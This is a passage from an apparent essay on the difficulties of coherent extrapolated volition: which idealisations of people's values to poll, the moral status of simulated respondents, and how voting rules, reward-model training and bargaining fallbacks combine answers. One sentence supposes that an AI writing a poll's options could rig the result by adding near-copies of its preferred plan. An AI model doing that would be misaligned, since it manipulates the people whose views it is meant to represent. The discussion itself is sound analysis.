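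Some of this spread arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, and the range doesn't show that any one person's answers would vary that much. But Baum thinks much of the variation came from the procedures. If so, an AI that took its attitude to the future from one study might prepare for the next million years or use everything up now, depending on which study it used.

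Designers could choose whichever method gives the answer they think is better. Baum compares this to nudging, as when a state makes everyone an organ donor by default but lets anyone opt out. Designers could also let each person decide how the AI should measure her values. Many people would never decide, so the designers would have to pick a default, which is the kind of ethical choice they hoped to leave to the poll.

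People not yet born can't be measured directly. If they have standing, Baum suggests measuring them by proxy, as when an absent voter asks a trusted friend to vote for her. Designers must then choose the proxy and how to measure what the proxy thinks. AIs might be the easiest respondents to measure, because designers may be able to read an AI's values from its source code, though other methods could still give different answers.

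Reflection can uncover contradictions in a person's values, although Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that extrapolation would resolve the contradictions in what the person wants today. Moral philosophers have proved "impossibility theorems", which show that no theory can satisfy certain sets of principles that each look plausible. Someone who reflects long enough to discover such a conflict still has to decide which principle to give up.

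### What people learn, and in what order

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. Cases like hers have led many philosophers to think that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind these theories, that a person's good must be connected to what moves her and that her motives are better when she knows the facts.

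Correcting the woman's mistake requires hardly any judgment about values, since she presumably wants a happy marriage and is only wrong about how to get one. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author compares CEV with full-information theories, and a comment under it outlines how an AI could make such corrections. The AI would separate what a person wants from what she believes, then replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones.

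This works only if wants can be cleanly separated from beliefs. Suppose Tomas loves his country partly because he believes it has never fought an unjust war. If he learns that it has, he may love it less, or he may love it anyway. His reaction may depend on whether he hears the news from a gloating foreigner or from his grandfather, who fought in the war and regrets it.

The order in which people learn things can also affect their values. Mira reads a monk's memoir, admires him, and then reads a history of abuse in monasteries. She ends up devout but wary of institutions. If she had read the history first, she might never have taken the monk seriously. She knows the same facts either way, so "what Mira would want if she knew everything" may not describe a single set of values. Nobody has measured how often this would happen to people with unlimited time to reread and reconsider.

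A mind that could take in every fact at once would avoid the problem of order, but it would have to be vastly larger than Mira's and might want things she couldn't understand. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's 1994 objection that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a being that knows how every friendship will end may not see why anyone takes risks for a friend.

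People also need concepts before they can have a view. Someone in 1700 could not have had an opinion on whether insurers may see their customers' genetic data, because she had no concept of a gene. If a teacher explained the genome by comparing it to a private diary, she would probably be more protective of the data than if the teacher compared it to a record of debts. A powerful AI may have options that nobody alive has the concepts to describe. Whoever chooses the analogies for explaining those options will influence the answers, even if every analogy is fair.

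### How long they think, in whose company and with what abilities

Baum doubts that longer reflection would improve people's values. Moral philosophers reflect on ethics for a living, and some of them follow an intuition to an extreme conclusion. David Benatar, for example, argues that bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them, so nobody should have children and humanity should die out after the present generation. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want this before he took up the question, and thinks that in such a case the earlier, common-sense values were better.

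Benatar could reply that he discovered an unwelcome truth and that Baum is judging it by the values it overturned. Counting philosophers can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what makes an outcome of reflection good. Baum also concedes that perhaps nobody yet knows whether cases like Benatar's are typical.

Any fixed limit on thinking time is hard to defend too, unless opinions settle before it runs out. If designers allow a thousand years, a critic can ask what the simulated people would have concluded after two thousand. The designers could add copies of each person to check every step of the reasoning, and more copies to check the checkers, but they would have to stop adding checkers at some point.

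Yudkowsky wanted people to grow up together in the extrapolation because he thought company makes them nicer. Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. Those philosophers are weak evidence for solitude, since they read each other's books and nobody has counted the solitary thinkers who went badly wrong. Designers who put people together must also decide who is with whom, because a farmer who spends a century talking to other farmers may reach different conclusions about animals from one who spends it with vegetarians.

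Designers could also improve people's abilities, for example by giving someone a more vivid imagination so that she grasps what a famine is like for the people in it. But whether she then favours harsher or milder punishment for murder may depend on whether she imagines the victim's pain or forty years in a cell. Arbital's list of the changes in CEV includes better self-control. With better self-control, Huckleberry Finn in Mark Twain's novel would have turned in his friend Jim, who had escaped from slavery, because he believed he ought to but couldn't bring himself to do it.

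Simulated people also learn from the world they live in. Designers who believe that hard work always pays might build a world in which it does. After living there for centuries, the simulated people might conclude that the poor deserve their poverty. Their reasoning would be sound, but they would have seen only what the designers expected to be true. To choose an environment, or any other change, designers must rely on some theory of how people become wise. They can't test that theory by whether it produces wise people unless they can already recognise wisdom.

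### Why trust an ideal adviser?

Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her doesn't, because she already knows. Several philosophers therefore ask what the ideal version would advise the actual person to do. Rosati (1995) named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and described them as moving people from their limited perspectives to a bird's-eye view of all the lives they might lead.

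Sobel raised four objections to such theories in 1994, and crazy88's post applies them to the part of CEV that extrapolates a single person:

1. A person has many ideal versions, one for each moment of her life, and they may give conflicting advice.
2. Some lives can be judged only from experience, but living one life can prevent a person from judging another fairly. The ideal version might therefore live each life in turn, lose her memory after each, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a nun's life after also living as a gambler may be nothing like living as a nun.
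3. The repeated amnesia might drive her mad.
4. After living at such heights, she might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, as someone with severe brain damage might seem to her former self.

In reply, the post proposes a parliament. The AI simulates many versions of one person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions become members, who vote and trade. Members can disagree, and none has to live every life or lose her memory, so this model avoids the first three objections. But members may misjudge the lives they haven't led. If most possible paths lead to madness, a parliament chosen at random would be mad as well.

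The parliament is a weaker answer to the fourth objection. The AI could tell the advisers to judge each life on its own terms rather than by comparison with their own. But people judge their lives by comparison, so this instruction would change how the person values things, not just what she knows.

The post's more general defence is that CEV only has to poll people accurately enough to produce a decent future. It doesn't have to define what is good for someone, which would require being right in every case. This is a good reason not to abandon the project over strange cases, such as an adviser who has lived ten thousand lives. It also means that someone needs an idea of a decent future to decide how accurate the poll must be.

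In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that values depend on people's attitudes should idealise those attitudes at all. His argument, which Sobel sets out, uses a watch. We change a watch's battery because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it five o'clock, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to change the battery. In the same way, improving people's judgement makes sense if there are independent truths about value for them to discover, but if their attitudes create value, it is unclear why their present attitudes aren't good enough. Enoch suspected that philosophers idealise in order to rig their theories to give answers they already accept.

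*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post on Sobel's work, expresses uncertainty about how relevant Enoch's objection is to CEV. If designers believe in independent moral truths and use the poll only to find them, they do have a reason to improve the respondents, since doing so could make the poll more accurate.

Sobel's answer is for people who don't believe in independent truths. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These precautions improve the test even though her favourite flavour depends entirely on her, because they show her more accurately what eating each flavour would be like. Sobel also doubts that anyone idealises to rig the result, since hardly anyone can know what a highly idealised person would want. This second reply helps less if a project's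 designers can look at the result, veto it and try again.

According to Sobel, Enoch conceded that his objection isn't a problem for philosophers who openly propose to revise what people mean by value. A later reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again disputed Sobel's defence.

The ice-cream test justifies only some of the changes that CEV needs. It supports telling people what their options are like and removing temporary distortions, such as the taste of toothpaste before the first spoonful. It doesn't justify refining the taster's palate, or helping her prefer vanilla because she has always wished she did. Making simulated people more empathetic, more intelligent or closer to who they wish to be therefore needs a different defence.

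### The case of Mahatma Armstrong

In a post about a character he calls Mahatma Armstrong, Armstrong imagines becoming more and more the person he wants to be:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to put humans above animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
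4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience is vague and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be beauty in everything, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 can't bear to see animals eating one another and destroying valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

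Each Armstrong chooses to become the next one, but the first is appalled by the last. Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He doesn't think the final values are any better for having developed from his own, because torture could also lead him step by step to almost any values. If someone objects that he wanted to follow this path, he answers that he now knows where it leads and wants a different one. He likes the idea of becoming more altruistic, controlling his own motives and learning more, but if those changes lead to Armstrong 7, he would have to give up at least one of them.

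Several commenters reply that the steps contain bad reasoning. A vague boundary of sentience doesn't make a worm as sentient as a person. The fifth step is circular because it amounts to valuing whatever is valuable. One commenter would start by asking what the altruism is for. If it is meant to increase pleasure and reduce pain, it covers higher animals but not rocks. A more intelligent Armstrong would probably notice these problems.

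These replies address the example but not the worry behind it, because sound reasoning can also lead to unwelcome conclusions. One commenter points to impossibility results in population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off they should be. Every theory in the field conflicts with at least one strong intuition, so even a perfect reasoner has to accept something that seemed wrong at the start.

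Someone could give the first Armstrong a veto. He might approve each step, or argue with Armstrong 7 and accept the final values only if the argument convinces him. Another commenter suggests limiting revisions to two or three, and perhaps raising the limit later. But the same commenter points out that a committed racist with a veto would never accept a less racist version of himself. A third imagines a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because the same argument would lead to rights for women. The man is right about what the argument implies, but his horror at that conclusion is a bad reason to reject it.

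The designers could instead look for a rule that forbids the bad steps and permits the good ones. One commenter imagines showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what extrapolation should not do. The AI asks which step was the first mistake and what general rule it broke. The human doesn't know, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter, but the AI then asks him for a general rule for which ways of making him smarter are safe.

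Other commenters discuss how many end points such a process might have. If ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand end points, the process would have a large influence on the result. One commenter takes this as a sign that the process is flawed, but another points out that most searches for a best answer have far fewer end points than starting points. So people could end up agreeing because they discovered something or because the process pushed them all in the same direction, and designers would need to know which.

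### Values with a suspicious history

The simulated people could also learn where their values came from. Parents care more about their own children than about strangers' children, partly because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. An evolutionary debunking argument casts doubt on a value by explaining how it evolved. Evolution would have made parents partial whether or not partiality is right, so their feeling that it is right is poor evidence that it is.

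Whether this should change anyone's mind depends on what values are. If moral truths exist independently of us, a feeling we would have whatever those truths were is a bad guide to them. But if what matters to people depends on what they care about, a mother can accept the whole explanation and love her children as before. Designers who tell the AI to discount debunked values have therefore taken a side in a dispute about the nature of ethics. They must also decide which values to discount, because evolution also helps explain why people dislike pain, and few people would want an AI to discount that.

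The designers could tell the simulated people about the argument and let them judge it. That is less intrusive than deleting the suspect feelings, but the designers still have to decide how to present the argument. Someone told that "evolution tricked you into loving your children" may respond differently from someone told that evolution made her capable of love.

### The people inside the simulation

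An emulated brain that thinks as its owner would may also suffer as she would, unlike a table of survey probabilities, which contains no one who could suffer. In their post, crazy88 and a co-author warn that accurate simulation may create beings to whom someone has moral responsibilities. People disagree about whether an artificial mind can matter morally, and they might want the poll to settle that question. But the AI has to treat the simulated people in some way before any of them can answer.

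The AI would then have to make moral decisions about what look like ordinary computing operations. A simulated person may not notice that she was paused for a year, but if nobody ever restarts her, the pause may be as bad as death. Deleting her once she has answered may be killing her. The AI could store her instead, but that helps only if somebody later gives her a life worth having. Copying a person who is in pain may double the pain. A designer who thinks only biological creatures can suffer will see no harm in any of this, but a mistake could affect billions of simulated people.

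Sobel's amnesia procedure would be especially dangerous. To judge every possible life, the ideal adviser would have to live some of them as a slave or a torture victim. Sobel worried that she might go mad and give bad advice. If she can suffer, putting her through those lives may be seriously wrong even if her advice is excellent.

Designers could protect simulated people by removing their pain, but this might change their answers. Suppose designers ask whether doctors may help terminally ill patients die. A simulated patient in agony may answer differently from one who has only read about agony. Designers could instead simulate people who have recovered from severe pain and remember it well, though memory can soften or exaggerate pain. They therefore have to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid cruelty, and they can't use the poll to decide this without first simulating somebody.

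The AI could try to predict the answers without simulating anyone, as Christiano's defenders suggested. This would avoid the dilemma if a rough model of a person were accurate enough. But a model that predicts how someone would respond to months of pain might need so much detail that it feels the pain. Nobody knows how much detail a model needs to feel pain, so designers would have to choose a limit without knowing whether it was safe.

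Getting a person's consent before copying her may not be enough to protect the copy. Ana might agree to let the AI copy her brain and delete the copy afterwards. When the copy wakes up, she remembers agreeing, but she is now the one facing deletion. A patient who agrees to surgery also accepts pain on behalf of her later self, but she expects to be better off for it. The AI could ask the copy for her own consent, but only after creating her and starting to run her. If she refuses, the AI has to decide whether to keep her running, pause her or delete her.

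If the AI polls only people who consent, it excludes everyone who objects to being copied. Those people probably have unusual views on artificial minds, so leaving them out could bias the poll on that subject. If the AI simulates them anyway, it overrides the objection they would most like it to respect.

The AI would need a definition of coercion to follow a rule against coercing simulated people. On a common definition, one person coerces another by threatening to make her worse off unless she complies. Suppose the AI tells Ana's copy that it will switch her off unless she answers. This is a threat if she has a right to go on running, but a condition attached to a favour if running her is a favour the AI may withdraw at any time. Two people who both condemn coercion can therefore disagree about whether the AI has coerced her, because they disagree about what she was entitled to beforehand.

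Persuasion is just as hard to regulate. In the discussion of Armstrong's seven steps, one commenter proposes a debate between the first and last Armstrongs in which neither may use a method the other would consider unfair if he knew all the facts. Another asks what happens if wiser beings consider hypnosis an ethical way to persuade less intelligent ones, perhaps on the grounds that slow, patient argument wastes resources that could save lives. A third doubts that the AI could apply the rule, because it would have to work out which facts are morally relevant, and an AI that could do that wouldn't need CEV.

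The simulated people can't settle the definition of coercion in advance either, because those whom the AI has already pressured may approve of the pressure. Designers could broadly ban threats, deliberate pain, deception, and changing memories or motives without permission. This would protect the simulated people even if the designers were unsure exactly what coercion is. But it would also limit how far designers could idealise them, because it would rule out the amnesia procedure and any surprise test of what someone does under stress, and would leave cruel desires in place unless the person agreed to lose them.

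### Conditions that most people could accept

People with opposed values often want the same improvements for their own purposes. A motorist and an environmentalist both gain from accurate figures on how much fuel a car burns at different speeds. Most people would also accept that respondents should be sober and rested, understand the question, see no forged evidence, and be able to correct an answer given by mistake. These conditions help people express the values they already have. Some people would still object. A believer who thinks it sinful to read attacks on his faith might refuse even accurate information, and overruling him means taking a position on whether he has a right not to know.

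Other changes alter what people care about, or favor some of their existing concerns over others. Designers can determine someone's final answer by giving her more empathy, extending her reflection while her opinions are still changing, choosing her companions, or deleting desires she disapproves of. Whether a change is harmless or decisive also depends on the question. More empathy would hardly affect a choice between two equally good bridge designs, but it could reverse someone's view of factory farming.

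Designers could run the poll under several versions of each disputed condition (short and long reflection, alone and in company, with and without added empathy) and let the AI act only on answers that stay the same in every run. But each extra run could create more simulated people who can suffer, so the designers would have to weigh the benefit of checking an answer against the possible harm to those people.

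## How the answers are combined

The simulated people may disagree even after designers decide whom to simulate and what to tell them, so some rule must combine their answers into one result. Suppose an AI asks 100 of them what to do with distant planets. Option A leaves every planet wild, option B settles half of them, and option C settles them all. Forty rank the options A, B, C; 35 rank them C, B, A; and 25 rank them B, C, A.

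Four well-known rules give three different winners:

- Plurality counts only first choices. A has 40, C has 35 and B has 25, so A wins.
- Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first choices and passes each of its votes to that voter's next choice. B drops out, its 25 votes go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.
- Pairwise majority puts each pair of options to a vote. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B wins.
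- The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for a third. A gets 80 points, B gets 125 and C gets 95, so B wins.

Each count uses the same rankings, so a designer who saw them before choosing the rule could choose the winner. She could also defend any choice, since A is the favourite of the largest group, most people prefer C to A, and nobody ranks B last.

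### How strongly people feel

Rankings leave out how much people care. Suppose the AI also asks for scores:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 35 people | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 25 people | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Adding up the raw scores gives A 400, B 185 and C 155, so A wins. But perhaps the 40 people use bigger numbers than everyone else. To correct for this, the AI could rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. The 40 now give B 0.1, while the 35 give it 0.67 and the 25 give it 1. The totals become A 40, B 52.3 and C 51.7, so B narrowly wins.

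Rescaling gives everyone the same influence, but it treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. If the 40 would grieve all their lives over a ruined planet and the others have only a slight preference, the rescaled scores don't show the difference. Raw totals include the grief, but they give more power to anyone who feels more intensely. In the extreme case, one person's feelings outweigh everybody else's. Philosophers call such a person a utility monster. A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post, points out that people would have an incentive to become one, just as they have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes.

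An AI that could read brains might measure the intensity of people's feelings directly, but somebody would still have to decide whether a person who feels everything twice as strongly should have twice the influence. The economist Kenneth Arrow went further and doubted that it made any sense to add one person's utility to another's. That seems too strong, because parents can easily judge that one child's broken arm matters more than another's wish for ice cream. But choosing between options with scores of 52.3 and 51.7 requires comparing people's feelings more precisely than everyday judgement can.

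Another defect of rescaling is that the result can depend on options nobody wants. Suppose the AI adds option D, which blows up the planets. The groups of 40 and 35 score it 0, and the group of 25 scores it −3. That last group's scores now run from −3 to 3, so they rescale to 1 for B, 0.83 for C and 0.5 for A. The totals become 52.5 for A, 52.3 for B and 55.8 for C. Adding D makes C the winner, although everyone ranks D last or joint last.

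The LessWrong post cites a 1977 proof by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler that this kind of problem extends well beyond one method of rescaling. As a commenter explains it, the proof assumes that only the relative sizes of a person's scores mean anything. The results of a reasonable rule must then either jump as people's scores change or depend on which options are on the list.

Yudkowsky asked in the same discussion what was wrong with adding up everyone's utilities. He mentioned theorems by Armstrong suggesting that it is very hard to capture every possible gain from trade without adding utilities in some sense, and said the big issue was the scale. He imagined a trade in which he gains one small happy creature for every star's worth of paperclips gained by an AI that wants only paperclips. The trade would leave him better off, but he would still want to refuse it. He suggested comparing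 the amounts of matter that each side's wishes affect, or holding an auction in which everyone has the same money. Each suggestion makes people equal in some respect, which somebody has to choose.

Some people also refuse to put a number on what they care about. Seth Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may ever pollute excessively and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. An AI might measure both views as infinitely strong and opposed. It could cap everyone's strength of feeling, but that would misrepresent people who believe that some things should never be traded off against others.

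### What Arrow proved

Even a rule that uses only rankings can fail. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle instead of a winner, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no better rule of this kind avoids every such problem. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains it, is about rules that take everyone's ranking and return a collective preference. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people (at least two), no rule meets all of these conditions:

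1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the result puts *x* above *y*.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the result puts *x* above *y* depends only on how each person ranks those two.
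5. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the result always follows.

Pairwise majority fails the second condition, and the Borda count fails the fourth. Suppose the planners add C′, which is the same as C but with slightly uglier cities, so all 100 people rank it just below C. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. C now wins with 195 points to B's 190. If everyone had ranked C′ last instead, while keeping B and C in the same order, B would have beaten C by 225 to 195.

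One way around the theorem is to give up the first condition and hope that people's rankings fit a pattern. The economist Duncan Black studied the case where options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Majority voting doesn't produce a circle in that case. The 100 people fit the pattern, because B lies between leaving every planet wild and settling them all. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no line fits the three people in Condorcet's circle. Moral questions often involve several considerations, so simulated people might not fit one either.

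Another solution is to count how strongly people feel, but this brings back the problem of comparing those strengths. A rule could also use chance, for example by drawing one ballot at random and following it.

CEV avoids this problem in another way, because it needs only the points on which people agree, not a complete ranking. But the 100 people don't unanimously rank any option above another, so an AI that required unanimity would do nothing. The planets would then stay wild, which is option A, the option that 60 of the people rank last.

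Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and recognised that a good rule need not always satisfy all of them. The theorem therefore shows that designers who rely on rankings must give up at least one attractive condition, not that polling is impossible. It doesn't specify which condition they should give up.

### The voting rule inside chatbot training

Companies already combine people's judgements when they train chatbots. Annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company trains a "reward model" to predict these choices by scoring answers, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box" because it turns conflicting judgements into one result without a stated voting rule.

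The rule turns out to be close to the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the proof for an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Let *r(y)* be the score of answer *y*. The standard method, named after Bradley and Terry, predicts that an annotator will prefer *y* to *z* with probability *σ(r(y) − r(z))*, where *σ(t)* = 1/(1 + *e⁻ᵗ*). Define *Borda(y)* as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers *y* to a randomly drawn alternative *z*. When the scores fit the data as well as possible,

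*Borda(y)* = the average over *z* of *σ(r(y) − r(z))*

The right-hand side increases with *r(y)*, so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. This is true even if annotators disagree in ways that the prediction formula doesn't fit.

If the 100 people were annotators, a reward model trained on their choices would score B highest, because a randomly chosen person prefers B to a randomly drawn alternative 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for C and 40 per cent for A. Ranking answers this way is called the Borda count. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate, though critics complain that it rewards bland answers.

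Many developers change the rule unintentionally by replacing each split of opinion with the majority's choice before training, so that a 51 to 49 split counts the same as 99 to 1. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win.

The weakness that C′ exposed matters more for language models than for elections, because a model can easily produce the same answer in many wordings. The number of near-copies may then affect which answer gets the highest reward. If the company trains the chatbot hard on those rewards, even a small gap between two scores can greatly change what the chatbot says. An AI that wrote a poll's options could influence the result in the same way, by including several versions of the plan it prefers.

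*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, also has a counterpart in voting theory. Instead of scoring each answer, this method looks for a mixture of answers that does well against any rival in pairwise comparisons. For the three people in Condorcet's circle, the mixture would give each option a third of the time. That may suit a chatbot, which can answer similar questions millions of times, but a single decision, such as whether to settle a planet, can't be divided this way.

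### Combining values within one person

A poll needs rules for combining answers even before it compares one person with another. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of aggregation. (Kevin Baum is not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing and measurement.) Choice aggregation turns many people's rankings into a collective choice. Value aggregation combines the considerations behind a single moral judgement, such as privacy and truth. Uncertainty aggregation combines judgements across different possible facts and moral views, weighted by how likely each is.

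One example of value aggregation is an AI that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses an important historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and respects its public domain status, but fails to protect the child's dignity. If the AI counts the points in favour of each option, leaving it up wins by two to one. If it looks only at one decisive consideration for each option, both may come out badly and tie. If any serious objection rules an option out, neither is acceptable. Every simulated person in a poll would have to weigh considerations like these before ranking the options.

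Even one person's preferences can form Condorcet's circle. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experimenters have produced circular preferences by choosing items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. Someone who wanted to help her could let her choose from all three at once, give her the one she would enjoy most, or explain the circle and then ask what she wants. These methods might lead to different pizzas. Arbital's article is surely right that any of them is better than refusing to feed her, but the choice of method would matter more for a question such as how to treat animals.

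Uncertainty about a person's values also brings back the problem of scale. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ana would decide, on reflection, that chickens matter as much as people. If it multiplies each possible view by its probability and adds up the results, the view that counts chickens fully might determine the total even at 10 per cent, because there are billions of chickens. The AI would need a way to compare the strength of two views Ana might hold, just as it needs a way to compare two people.

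Baum and Slavkovik agree with Seth Baum that polling society "merely relocates" the moral judgement. They want designers to make their assumptions explicit so people can challenge and revise them.

### What happens if bargaining fails

CEV could avoid a fixed voting formula by letting people's representatives bargain. Arbital's article borrows a model that Bostrom proposed for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each person has a delegate in a parliament, and the delegates negotiate and vote. They must act as if the AI will choose the outcome by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, although it won't actually do so. This gives small groups something to bargain with. If negotiations fail and each delegate votes for her own favourite, the lottery they must assume is equivalent to choosing a dictator at random.

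In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing that this fallback could be disastrous. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everybody else. They really want this and aren't just threatening it to get a better deal. For an ordinary person, heaven is worth 1, an empty future is worth 0, and hell is worth −100, because it is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Her fallback is a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance of hell:

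0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than an empty future, so the 99 per cent would give up everything for safety, and the 1 per cent could take the whole future.

More generally, if a fraction *p* of people want hell and hell is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the fallback is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*. This is negative whenever *h* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. That threshold is 99 if 1 per cent of people want hell and 999,999 if one in a million do, but nobody knows how bad a hell a superintelligence could create.

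In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a LessWrong post, Cederborg describes an outcome worse than losing everything. A few fanatics want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible, and the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser punishment to avoid risking the worst one. Suppose the fanatics are 1 per cent of the population, heaven is worth 1 to the heretics, and the worst punishment is worth −1,000. The heretics' fallback is a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance of the worst punishment, which is worth 0.99 − 10, or −9.01. They would therefore accept a certain punishment worth −9. The fanatics would also accept it if they preferred it to a 1 per cent chance of the worst punishment. Cederborg points out that the lesser punishment can be almost unimaginably bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

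He assumes the AI has extrapolated everyone perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from misreading anybody. Extrapolation might still reduce the number of fanatics by correcting false beliefs, but it might not change people who simply enjoy cruelty.

Yudkowsky accepts that this is more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point, so designers would have to choose another. If the fallback were for the AI to do nothing, people who are already rich and powerful could hold out for better terms than everyone else. If everyone received an equal share of resources, fanatics could use theirs to create victims, unless the designers had already forbidden it.

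### Preferences about other people

Cederborg warns that without the imaginary lottery, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Suppose 51 of the 100 simulated people would find life slightly more convenient with the other 49 as their servants, and the 49 are horrified by the idea. A majority vote counts the mild preference and the horror equally, so the 49 become servants. Adding up raw scores could protect them. If servitude is 100 times as bad for each servant as it is good for each master, the totals are 4,900 against and 51 in favour. But if these are the only two options and the AI rescales everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, servitude wins by 51 to 49.

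Cederborg traces both dangers to the same source. An AI that does what a group wants will adopt preferences about an individual, whom he calls Steve, while giving Steve almost no influence over which ones. He thinks this is true of every version of CEV. He proposes that the AI ignore any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule protects everyone else in the poll. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics would no longer count, so their delegates could not use it as a threat.

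This resembles a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, which leaves some decisions to the individual, whatever the group prefers. Baum and Slavkovik also discuss it. Sen proved in 1970 that this condition can conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather nobody read it, but would read it himself to keep it from the lewd man. The lewd man would like to read it, but would rather the prude had to. Both therefore prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. But if each decides for himself, the lewd man reads it and the prude doesn't.

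Cederborg's rule seems to favor individual choice here, because it excludes each man's wishes about what the other reads. But the prude might say that he wants to protect the lewd man's character, and the AI would have to decide whether this counts as concern for the lewd man's well-being. An inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls could also claim to be acting for their good. Designers could exclude the inquisitor by defining well-being to rule out torture, but they would have to do this before the poll. Cederborg is probably right that any common-sense definition would stop fanatics who openly want to cause as much pain as possible. But the rule would protect animals and artificial people only if the designers included them in the group it covers.

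### Would agreement make the rule unimportant?

Seth Baum accepts that how the answers are combined would be irrelevant if people agreed, but he says designers can't count on this in advance. A defender of polling could argue that well-informed people would agree if they had thought for long enough, and Baum mentions a theory that all superintelligent beings tend towards the same values.

If all 100 people put B first, B wins under every rule discussed here, even if they disagree about A and C. People seem most likely to agree this broadly about catastrophes.

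How much disagreement a poll can tolerate depends on the rule. An option that 51 of 100 people put first wins under plurality, instant runoff and pairwise majority, but it can lose under the Borda count. If 51 people rank the options B, C, A and 49 rank them C, A, B, then B gets 102 points and C gets 149. Under raw totals, one person who gives enormous scores can overrule everyone else. With a random dictator as the fallback, even 99 per cent agreement may not be enough. So the reply works best with rules that stop a small minority from overturning a broad consensus. But some of those rules let the majority harm the minority, as in the example of the 49 servants.

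People can also have the same values and still want different things. Two castaways who care most about their own survival will each want the last seat in the lifeboat for themselves, and learning more about their situation won't resolve the conflict. Their values would have to change before they could agree.

Idealisation might produce that kind of change. Suppose the 40 people who want the planets left wild spend a simulated century living among settlers and come to prefer option C. The 35 already preferred it, so C now wins under all four voting rules, which originally gave conflicting results. The choice of rule no longer matters, but only because the designers decided the result when they chose whom the 40 would live among.

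## Whether the people polled can choose the rules of the poll

The designers could have asked the 40 people whom they wanted to live among. An AI could ask everyone in the poll what they want to learn and how long they want to think before answering, who else should vote, and how to combine the answers. People have opinions about these choices, although Baum argues that designers can't hand them over. A juror may want to hear both sides before anyone asks for her verdict, and a drinker may want his friends to ignore what he says when he is drunk. An AI that followed such wishes would impose less of its designers' ethics, and wouldn't let strangers decide what counts as improving someone else.

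A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how to change or combine them. Stuart Armstrong's research agenda uses each person's meta-preferences to settle conflicts among their other preferences.

### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong wants to turn one person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function. He expects a utility function to survive self-improvement better than a tangle of separate wishes, and to be easier to apply to new situations. The method has four steps:

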